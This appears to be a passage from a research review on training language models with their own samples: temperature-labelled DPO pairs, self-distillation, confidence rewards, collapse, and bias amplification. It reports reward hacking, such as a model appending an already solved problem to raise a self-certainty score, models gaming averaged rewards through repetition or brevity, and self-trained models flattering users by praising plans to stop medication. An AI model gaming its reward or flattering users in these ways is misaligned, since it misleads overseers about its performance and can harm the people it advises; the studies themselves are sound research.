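To test whether the high-temperature samples helped simply because many were good programs, Zhang and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at T = 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of the samples contained no extractable code, and even promising ones often broke down into a jumble of languages. The final training loss was 11.29, which means the model typically gave the sampled tokens a probability of about 1 in 80,000.

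Fine-tuning on this material still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. The 48.1% is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 100 combinations of training checkpoint and evaluation temperature, all compared on the benchmark itself. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, so the improvement isn't limited to one lucky choice. The improvement depended on truncation during evaluation and disappeared when the evaluation temperature reached 1.3.

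The multiplication rule does not explain this result well. The best evaluation temperature was 0.9, giving a product of 1.8, far above the peak at 1.2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that perfectly learned untruncated samples would be no better than the original sampled at a suitable temperature. The original did not score above 43.5% at any temperature in their sweep, so training probably had an effect that the formula omits. The experiment is good evidence that a gain does not require correct programs, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism.

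### What this means for temperature pairs

A temperature label and simple self-distillation both push towards the right token at locks, but they push in opposite directions at forks. For the three workable tokens in the example, ideal DPO with temperatures of 0.5 and 1 and β = 0.5 gives probabilities of about 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05, while the truncated samples at T = 1.6 give 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. If the Qwen models improved on hard problems because they could try several approaches, a temperature label would train that ability away.

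This is not a reason to reverse the labels in DPO so that the high-temperature sample is preferred. Fine-tuning on high-temperature samples gives the model a fixed set of probabilities to copy. DPO on reversed labels has no such target, and in the idealised case derived earlier, the model ends up producing nonsense.

Low-temperature samples may still be useful. Llama gained 3.5 points after training on samples from T = 0.8, slightly below the 0.9 that Zhang and colleagues used to evaluate the original model. They did not use DPO, so they could not observe the effect of making a high-temperature answer less likely. They also trained only on programming problems, where a single wrong token often ruins an answer. Removing unlikely tokens may matter much less in a story or a piece of advice.

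The training lowered some models' scores outside programming contests. The two 30-billion-parameter models hardly changed on mathematics, general knowledge and other coding tests, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell commands. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the AIME, often because it wrote a block of code and never stated a final number.

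### Where unchecked samples did not help

Other researchers have had less success with unchecked samples. *UniSD* (2026), a study of several self-distillation methods, reports that a simple self-distillation baseline with 2,000 training examples scored at or slightly below the untrained model on both the training and test questions. The comparison covers only datasets where the baselines had already done worse than the untrained model, so it shows that the method can fail but not how often.

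Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, repeatedly trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to 3,000 factual questions, sampled at T = 1 with top-p truncation at 0.95. After five rounds, the model's accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test had barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it had become more confident. On the 20% of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

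Most of the extra confidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from truncation. When Sumit and colleagues removed both in a single run, the model's answers stayed as varied as before, which is consistent with the argument that training on untruncated samples at T = 1 has no effect on average. Repetition, rather than sampling temperature, may also explain some of the change in Apple's Instruct models, because their 2,500 training steps of 32 sequences amount to at least eight passes through the same 10,000 or so solutions.

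Truncation can also remove the right answer. Suppose a model gives "water" a probability of 0.95 and "food", the correct word, 0.05. At T = 1.6, "water" still has about 86%, so top-p truncation at 0.8 discards "food". The position looks like a lock, but its most likely word is wrong, and fine-tuning on the samples makes the mistake harder to correct.

### Letting the model check its own samples

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) sampled solutions from Qwen3-4B at T = 0.8 with top-p truncation at 0.95. Fine-tuning the model on all of these solutions, without checking them, lowered its scores on the programming benchmarks LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. Their lower temperature may help explain why Apple's Qwen models improved and this one did not, but the models, problems and training settings also differed.

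Lee and Liang then had the model check its solutions before training on them. For each question it wrote up to eight solutions, and each solution had to pass three checks:

- The model guesses the question from the solution alone, then judges whether the guess matches the real question.
- It looks for errors of fact and logic.
- It judges whether the final answer is correct.

The model repeated each check five times, and a single failure was enough to reject the solution. The developers supplied no answer key, no other model and no program to run the code. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained from training on the accepted solutions, averaged over two benchmarks per subject.

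| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

All the candidate solutions were sampled at the same temperature, so temperature cannot explain the benefit of filtering. The benefit also depended on the design of the check. Qwen3-4B's average gain in mathematics was 4.9 points instead of 8.4 when it was asked only whether each solution was correct.

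Like temperature pairs, this method keeps a hospital's messages on its own machines, but it takes up to 160 judging calls per question. The model may also accept its own incorrect solutions, and Lee and Liang warn that training on them can reinforce systematic errors and make the model more confident in flawed reasoning.

### How accurate the check has to be

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, measured how the benefit depends on a filter's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. They used programs to check answers, so their filters could add information the model lacked.

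In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote small computer games, and the filter kept those that launched without errors. In genres absent from the training data, three rounds of training raised the share of games that launched from 8.8% to 42.2%. A round of training on games selected by a looser filter, which accepted 887 of 888 candidates, left the share at 8.6%.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter model that solved 20.4% of a set of programming problems. They fine-tuned it on 1,300 of its own solutions and a fixed set of reference solutions, and controlled precision directly by varying how many of the 1,300 passed every test.

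| Share of solutions that were correct | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is close to proportional to precision, and with 23 training runs per row the pattern is unlikely to be chance. In a related test, solutions that were valid code but failed at least one test produced no gain. This is hard to reconcile with Apple's gain from training on near-gibberish, although Apple started from a much stronger model and deliberately shifted the sampling temperature. Training on partly correct programs may also help, since solutions that passed at least half the tests but not all raised the score by 2.1 points.

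Temperature is a very weak filter by this standard. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the best temperature in Apple's sweep was only 2.2 points more accurate than the worst. At the rate Zhou and colleagues measured, that much extra precision would add less than 0.2 points of performance. The rate comes from a different model, so this is only a rough estimate.

Accepting incorrect solutions harmed fine-tuning far more than discarding correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the accepted solutions with incorrect ones caused a 1.58-point drop. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions made almost no difference, as long as enough remained to fill the training set.

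Rejecting correct answers did harm in reinforcement learning, where the model is penalised for an answer that fails the check. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. When the check wrongly failed a quarter of the correct answers, the model's answers to the training problems scored 0.608 on the true tests, against 0.696 with an accurate check. The effect on new problems was too uncertain to measure.

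Like GRPO, DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers instead of leaving them out of training. Even at the worst temperature in Apple's sweep, about 41% of Qwen3-30B-Instruct's answers were correct. If those samples were the high-temperature side of the preference pairs, labelling by temperature would mark all of these correct answers as rejected.

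## Training that rewards the model's own confidence

Several research groups have trained models by reinforcement learning with the model's own confidence as the only reward. Accuracy often rises at first. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough set of tests, in which accuracy later fell under nearly every setting while the model became more confident. Labelling preference pairs by temperature also favours answers that the model finds likely, so doing it repeatedly could have the same effect.

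### Four ways to measure confidence

In the table, p is the current model's probability, L is the number of tokens in the answer, and the sums run over all V tokens in the vocabulary.

| Signal | Reward for an answer |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability | log p(answer) / L |
| Token entropy | average over positions of Σ p · log p |
| Self-certainty | average over positions of −(1/V) · Σ log(V · p) |
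| Agreement | share of sampled answers that reach the same final result |

Sequence probability is the confidence reward most similar to a temperature label. In the tablet example, the reward is log 0.5, or −0.69, for "water" and log 0.2, or −1.61, for "milk". Temperature labelling doesn't involve calculating these scores, so the chosen answer is sometimes the less likely one. With temperatures of 0.5 and 2, the chosen word is the likelier one in 72% of the pairs whose words differ. For long answers with many such choices, the share approaches 100%.

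Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token, and the reward is higher when entropy is lower. In the tablet example the entropy is 1.03 whichever word the model then picks, so the choice affects the reward only through the text that follows. The same is true of self-certainty, which measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the many thousands of unsuitable tokens.

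Agreement is measured by counting how many samples give the same answer, however they word it, so the most common answer can differ from the most probable text. Suppose a model recommends food in 60 different wordings, each with a probability of 1%, and water in a single wording with a probability of 40%. The water answer is the most probable text, but about 60% of samples recommend food. This counting requires final answers that software can compare, which mathematics problems have and advice usually lacks.

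### Why these rewards sharpen a model

If reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, weighted by β as in the theory behind DPO, the best solution is

p(y) ∝ q(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. He and colleagues apply this to majority voting, where an answer earns 1 if it agrees with the most common result and 0 otherwise. Every answer in the majority then becomes e^(1/β) times as likely relative to the rest. With β = 1, a majority result that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% if the process repeats with the new model as the reference.

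The majority result's share provably approaches 100% if the majority never changes and every update increases its share. In a check on four problems, the share was between 11% and 22% after five steps and above 98% after 50. In the ideal limit, the answers that reach the majority result keep their relative probabilities, so the model settles on one conclusion but still words it in different ways, whereas labelling pairs by temperature also narrows the wording.

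When the reward is the log-probability per token, the solution for answers of equal length L is q(y) raised to the power 1 + 1/(βL). This exponent has the same form as the one for temperature pairs.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses "sharpening" for any process that moves a model towards responses that score higher on its own measure of certainty. It treats low-temperature sampling, greedy decoding and beam search as rough, token-by-token ways to find such responses, and training as a way to avoid searching for them each time. Sharpening improves a model only if the responses it is more certain of also tend to be better, and the paper acknowledges that this can't be assumed in advance. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy rewards work only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability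 and its confidence correlates with correctness on the task.

Complete sharpening on separate questions raises accuracy if, and only if, the share of questions whose most likely result is correct exceeds the average probability of a correct result. The earlier example of 100 questions meets this condition, so accuracy there could rise from 41% to 60%. If the model's first option were correct on only 30 of the questions and its second on 60, complete sharpening would lower accuracy from 35% to 30%.

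Training can exceed this limit in practice. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority voting on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without using the answers. Its average accuracy in single attempts reached 68.1%, while a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the original model scored 50.8%, a difference of about five problems. The proof treats each problem separately, so it leaves out any improvement on one problem that comes from training on another.

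### Early gains from self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, report some of the best results for confidence rewards. They trained with GRPO, using self-certainty as the reward instead of the usual check against correct answers. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Reward | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics | Writing code | Predicting code output |
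|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, rewarding self-certainty worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. It worked better on code, which was not in the training data. Some of the gain probably came from the models learning to respond coherently. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 0.2% to 71.1% on grade-school mathematics, but before this training it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense.

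The result also depended on which version of the model calculated self-certainty. When a frozen copy of the original model was used, the trained model began appending an already solved problem to its answers after about 100 updates, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scores came from the current version of the model, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation. They also found that self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better after training than before.

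However, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that self-certainty can keep rising under Zhao and colleagues' method while accuracy falls. In one example, the model's average self-certainty rose from 93.7 at its best checkpoint to 101.6 at its last, yet it gave a wrong answer despite repeated checking. An average can also hide individual tokens that the model is unsure about.

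Even rewarding correct answers can weaken the link between confidence and correctness. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at the most important tokens during such training. Entropy fell for both right and wrong answers, but it fell faster for the wrong ones, and by the end the model was more confident in its mistakes.

### The rise and fall of accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and rewarded answers that matched the majority of eight samples. On problems from the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 competitions, the model at first did at least as well as one trained with correct answers. As training continued, agreement among its samples kept rising but accuracy fell.

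They then tuned four settings for each of five confidence rewards: the sampling temperature, the number of answers per problem, the number of problems per update and the penalty for diverging from the reference model. Nearly every configuration eventually made the model worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps (rounds of sampling and training), or roughly four passes through the data.

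Taking more votes per problem made the collapse come sooner, even though it should make the majority more reliable. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem and within 220 steps with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass through the data. The penalty for moving away from the reference model (β = 0.005) delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the majority labels unstable, while 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak accuracy.

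*JURY-RL* (2026) attributes part of this to how GRPO scales rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share v of the answers agrees with the majority, each of those answers receives √((1 − v)/v) and each dissenting answer receives −√(v/(1 − v)). With seven of eight answers in agreement, the majority answers get 0.38 each and the dissenter gets −2.65. The closer the samples come to full agreement, the harder training pushes down each remaining dissenting answer, even if it is correct.

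### How each reward fails

The five rewards led to three kinds of failure:

- **Gradual decline.** Majority voting and self-certainty held up best. Neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
- **Very short answers.** A reward equal to the whole answer's probability, without dividing by length, favours brevity because every extra token lowers the product. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003.
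- **Repetition.** Rewards for low entropy or high log-probability per token use an average, which a model can improve by adding text that is easy to predict. It learned to repeat itself.

These failures come from the confidence formulas as much as from sharpening. Labelling answers by temperature gives the model no formula to exploit, but DPO can still train it to give shorter or more repetitive answers if the low-temperature samples tend to be that way.

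### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. The reward was log-probability per token, the signal most similar to a temperature label. Training on each problem lasted 100 rounds, with eight sampled answers per round.

Only three greedy answers changed between right and wrong, with two becoming correct and one becoming incorrect. For the other 22 problems, training made the model more confident in the answer it already had. The outcome depended on whether the highest-reward sample was usually correct. For both corrected problems, the highest-reward samples were mostly correct even though the initial greedy answer was wrong.

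Training on one problem could nevertheless help with another. In one experiment, He and colleagues picked six problems whose highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. This strengthened its errors on those six, but its greedy answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Training directly on those two had also corrected them, so the model was already close to solving them. Sharpening can therefore spread between problems, but two favourable cases are too few to show how often it helps.

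Labelling samples by temperature could have the same mixed effect. Training on a leaflet where the model's most likely advice is wrong would strengthen that error, but might still improve its advice about a different drug.

### Why more data can be worse

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, training each model for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The pattern was the same when they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. Training on 32 problems repeated each one 600 times without a collapse, so heavy repetition alone did not cause the collapse on larger sets.

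In another run, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was initially wrong. After 100 steps, all the majority labels were still wrong, but the model had improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They suggest that a small dataset changes the model's answers to those few problems without changing its general behaviour. The model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

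Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a different explanation. In Ding's mathematical model, every problem has two possible answers. Training adjusts a separate parameter for each problem and one shared parameter that pushes all problems towards the same answer, much as a language model might develop a general preference for a particular number. With N problems, each separate parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one collects the signal from all of them. More problems therefore take longer to settle individually, which gives a shared drift more time to overturn them. Collapse begins at about

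N = log(1/δ) / ( λ² · log[F_max / F] )

problems. Here λ is the strength of the shared parameter, and δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the drift. F is the average push that a problem receives towards its current majority answer. With three votes per problem it equals p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the initial probability of that answer, and its maximum F_max is 0.096.

In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ² · N · log[F_max/F] reached about 2.6. If the model starts with 62% confidence, that happens at about 500 problems for λ = 0.1 and about 130 for λ = 0.2. Above 79% confidence, the shared drift dies out regardless of the number of problems. When Ding trained a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory predicted the outcomes of individual runs no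 more accurately than a rule that always predicts collapse.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also looks beyond single problems. It examines whether the errors in a majority-vote reward share a component across a batch, since errors that point in different directions can cancel. Temperature pairs seem worse in this respect, because every chosen answer differs from its rejected answer in the same way. Every pair would push the model towards likelier wording, so the drift wouldn't need a random imbalance to start it. Neither paper tested this.

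### Collapse as a measure of the starting model

The time before collapse varies greatly between models. Under majority voting, He and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout. A larger model can collapse sooner than a smaller one, as Qwen3-4B-Base did compared with Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

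They propose using the time a model takes to collapse as a measure of how well its confidence tracks correctness. The "model collapse step" is the point at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match those that correct answers would have earned. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training on correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the usual alternative, which compares a model's success rate in one attempt with its success rate in 256.

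With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and testing all seven took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. He and colleagues also say the measure needs no correct answers, which is true of the training, but their definition compares rewards with those answers. A developer would therefore still need an answer key or some other sign of collapse. Someone considering temperature labels could use such a run to check whether a model's confidence is worth reinforcing, but only for the kind of problem tested.

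### Preference pairs from agreement

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used agreement among a model's samples to label preference pairs for a version of DPO. They sampled eight solutions per mathematics problem at T = 0.7 and counted how many reached each final answer. In each pair, the chosen solution had the most common answer and the rejected solution had the least common. They dropped problems for which too few solutions shared the most common answer.

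After the first round, the model's answers became so consistent that it was hard to find one to use as the rejected answer. Prasad and colleagues therefore sampled eight more answers at T = 1.2. The higher temperature only supplied candidates, which were still labelled chosen or rejected by vote.

Their loss multiplies the DPO loss by the difference in vote share between the two answers, so pairs with close votes count for less. It also adds a term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3 8B Base under greedy decoding after two rounds.

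| Training | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Pairs labelled by an external reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Pairs labelled by agreement | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Pairs labelled by correct answers | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Ranking pairs by agreement among the model's own answers worked almost as well as ranking them by correctness, and better than using the external reward model, which misranked more pairs. An external judge is therefore not always better than a signal from the model itself. On grade-school problems, the trained model's greedy answers were also more accurate than the 51.8% scored by a vote over eight samples from the original model.

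The vote threshold trades label quality against quantity. Prasad and colleagues used the answer key for competition mathematics to measure how much more accurate the chosen solutions were than the rejected ones.

| Votes needed for the chosen answer | Accuracy gap | Training problems | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
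| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

Zhang and colleagues at Apple found a 2.2-point accuracy gap between the best and worst sampling temperatures for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct. Even the loosest vote threshold produced a gap eight times as large, though the models and tasks differ. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in DPO training of a model that reads product images. Lowering the required agreement among seven samples from 80% to 70% improved the results, but lowering it to 30% made them worse.

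The large gains may depend on starting with a model that has had little training in answering questions. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reran the agreement method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Greedy accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose only from 84.2% to 85.7%, while a vote over eight samples from the model before self-training scored 89.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the hardest competition problems rose from 45.4% to 49.6%.

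Jang and colleagues also found that solutions with popular answers often contain faulty reasoning, even when the final answer is right. In their method, they ask the model whether each solution's reasoning and answer are correct, and prefer the solution that the model more confidently judges to be correct. This method scored higher than agreement in six of eight comparisons under greedy decoding, tied in one and lost in one.

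Training on agreement is still limited by the knowledge already in the model. In *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (2024), a model with 1.1 billion parameters was trained on pairs of its most and least consistent answers. Giving the model a relevant document while it generated the preferred answers supplied facts that comparing its own samples could not, and this version beat the one without documents by 54 to 16.

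### What carries over to temperature pairs

One of He and colleagues' experiments comes close to a single round of offline training. They sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, calculated the majority-vote rewards once, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The model came to agree completely with the majority, and its accuracy on all three competition benchmarks dropped to zero. Fixed labels can therefore ruin a model in one round if the updates are large enough. The experiment used GRPO, for which their default settings have no penalty for moving away from the original model. DPO uses a reference model and β to limit such movement, and Choi and colleagues' single pass at β = 0.5 did not cause this damage when the two summaries were clearly different.

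One round of DPO also lacks the feedback loop of online training, in which a more confident model produces more uniform samples, which then receive higher rewards. Repeating the sampling and training creates that loop. If temperature acts on whole answers and each trained model becomes the next reference, the ideal exponents from each round multiply. With temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 5.4 after one round, about 30 after two and about 160 after three.

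A single round of offline DPO is less likely to produce the trick that Zhao and colleagues observed. Their model had to generate the extra solved problem during training and receive a reward for it, whereas offline DPO uses only answers already in the dataset, which the developer can read before training.

The safety of small datasets may not carry over to DPO on temperature pairs. The model trained by He and colleagues could stop changing once its samples agreed, because GRPO learns nothing from answers with equal rewards. A temperature pair keeps its label however confident the model becomes, so DPO can keep pushing the model further, as it did in Cho and colleagues' long runs on a small dataset.

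DPO may also make the model's confidence less reliable, and a second round of training would depend on that confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on several question-answering tasks, using the training labels as the chosen answers. After plain fine-tuning, the model's confidence matched its accuracy well, but DPO on the same data made the match worse. Many of the rejected answers were empty strings, so pairs of non-empty answers might do less harm.

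The early gains are the hardest to carry over to open-ended tasks, because nearly all of them come from problems with checkable answers. *Semantic Voting* (2025) extends agreement to open-ended tasks by comparing the meaning of sampled answers, and uses the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as DPO pairs. But He and colleagues could see when accuracy began to fall only because they had an answer key. A hospital training a model on patients' messages would have only the confidence measures, which kept improving throughout He and colleagues' training.

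## Which of the model's own biases are reinforced

A political slant, a stock phrase or a habit of flattery can't be checked against an answer key. Suppose a user asks whether to rent or buy a home, and either answer would be defensible. The model recommends renting 60% of the time and buying 40% of the time, and it always words each recommendation the same way.

At a temperature of 0.3 the model recommends renting in 79% of its answers, and at 0.9 in 61%. The two answers therefore disagree in 43% of the pairs, and in 71% of these disagreements the chosen answer recommends renting. The table shows the effect of the exponents derived earlier for these temperatures, 5.4 and 23.2, on this leaning towards renting and on weaker and stronger leanings.

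| Share before training | Ideal DPO, β = 0.5 | Ideal DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 55% | 72% |
| 55% | 75% | 99% |
| 60% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 75% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

The model ends up recommending renting nine times in ten, or practically always, although the training contained no new evidence about housing.

The result is the same wherever the 60% came from. It could reflect good evidence that renting suits most people who ask, or it could be the share of stories in which the model makes the doctor a man, or the share of replies that open by praising the question. The doctor stereotype only appears when someone counts across many stories. No single story is wrong, so a person who checked every pair would find nothing to correct.

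Temperature labels can also weaken a bad habit. If the model flatters the user in 40% of its answers, the same training with β = 0.5 reduces that to 10%. If it flatters the user every time, both answers in every pair are flattering and the habit stays. The leanings most likely to be reinforced are those that a model shows often but not always. A developer can look for them by sampling at both temperatures and counting how often each leaning appears, since the pairs will roughly favour whatever is more common in the low-temperature answers than in the high-temperature ones. This requires no answer key, but it only detects leanings that the developer chooses to count.

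No published experiment appears to have measured a model's social leanings, variety or calibration before and after training on temperature pairs. The closest result comes from Choi and colleagues, who used beam-search summaries as the chosen answers and found that copying increased over three rounds. The other evidence comes from related kinds of training, so applying it to temperature pairs is an inference.

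### Social and political leanings

A model's political leaning can grow when it trains repeatedly on its own text. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of every article, and they trained the next model on those versions. They repeated this for ten generations and used a separate classifier to measure each article's leaning.

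The original GPT-2 produced right-leaning articles 46.8% of the time. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation. The centrist share stayed near 35% during the self-training, so almost all of the growth in the right-leaning share came from a drop in left-leaning articles.

These synthetic articles resemble the chosen side of a temperature pair, because Wang and colleagues used deterministic decoding. However, there was no rejected side, and a third of the total rise came from the human articles, before any self-training. They also found that the neurons whose weights changed along with the political slant were largely different from the ones that tracked declining text quality, so text that remains readable is poor evidence that a slant has stayed the same.

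Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender and occupation. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it wrote itself at T = 0.9. The model either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography (the "seeded" version) or wrote a new biography when given three real examples (the "few-shot" version).

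In the bias test, the model chose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician, for each biography. The gap in the table is the squared difference between how often it chose correctly for men and for women, averaged across professions, so zero means it was equally accurate for both. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Round | Gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
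|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

After one round of seeded training, the gap widened while general knowledge barely changed, which supports Proskurina and colleagues' claim that bias can grow before the usual warning signs appear. The results from later rounds are less clear. In the few-shot version, the gap returned almost to its starting size, but by then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing. A second test, of how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence, showed no steady trend in either version.

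Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, came closer to the temperature recipe by labelling DPO pairs by which model wrote each answer, without comparing the answers. They first gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait, such as superstitious optimism, using 100 example answers. In each later cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, both sampled at T = 0.8. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each new model showed the trait.

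Superstition and a mystical, effusive tone increased across a wide range of settings, and in some runs their scores reached the maximum. Cynicism about human nature increased moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice barely increased. When each cycle restarted training from the original model instead of the latest one, the traits mostly stayed level or weakened.

Training a model simply to imitate its own answers seldom strengthened a trait, and the exceptions were hard to reproduce. When Roe and colleagues repeated runs in which a trait had grown, it grew again in 43 of 170 repeats that started from the same seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained the seeded model. They tested flattery only in this setting, and in the few runs where it grew, the models praised plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils.

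Roe and colleagues describe a proof in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that repeated self-training must strengthen a model's initial biases. But in their own experiments, the outcome depended on the training method and on whether each round of training built on the previous one.

Restarting from the original model looks like a sensible precaution for a developer who plans several rounds of temperature pairs. The experiment is only partly comparable, though, because the seeded model differed from the original in a known trait, whereas a temperature pair favours a trait only if low-temperature answers show it more often than high-temperature ones. The models' word choices also became less predictable as the traits grew, while sharpening makes them more predictable. The experiment shows that DPO can compound a consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers, but it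 doesn't show that temperature creates such a difference in superstition or cynicism.

### Loss of variety

Human preference labels can reward likely text too, though less directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, illustrate the problem with a model that they asked five times for a joke about coffee. Each time it told the same joke, in which the coffee gets mugged. They blame "typicality bias", a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text, and write the score behind a rater's choice as

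r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log q(y)

plus a noise term. Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, q is the original model's probability for the answer, and α measures how much raters favour likely text. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the likelier one more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

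Preference training on such scores has the ideal solution

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β)

The first factor has the same form as the optimum for temperature pairs, with α in place of 1/a − 1/b. Human labels also supply the second factor, so an unusual joke can still be preferred if it is funnier. Temperature labels lack this factor, so likelihood determines every comparison, even when the answers differ greatly in quality.

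The formula may overstate how much raters contribute. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from log-probabilities per token. If it averages them over each answer, the weight for a whole 200-token answer is 200 times smaller than α, and with β = 0.1 the exponent is only about 1.03. Pairs sampled at temperatures 0.3 and 0.9 give an exponent of 23.2. Raters' preference for familiar text would then explain only a small part of the narrowing that researchers observe after preference training.

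*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the answers to each question all had essentially the same meaning after alignment. The same review describes researchers tracing a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's training data. If such a pattern has become the model's most likely way to begin a story, preferring low-temperature samples would strengthen it further.

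Narrowing can be avoided. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) agrees that preference training has reduced variety, but found that some models give answers that are too varied for the task, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety. The sharpening from temperature pairs could improve a model whose answers are too varied.

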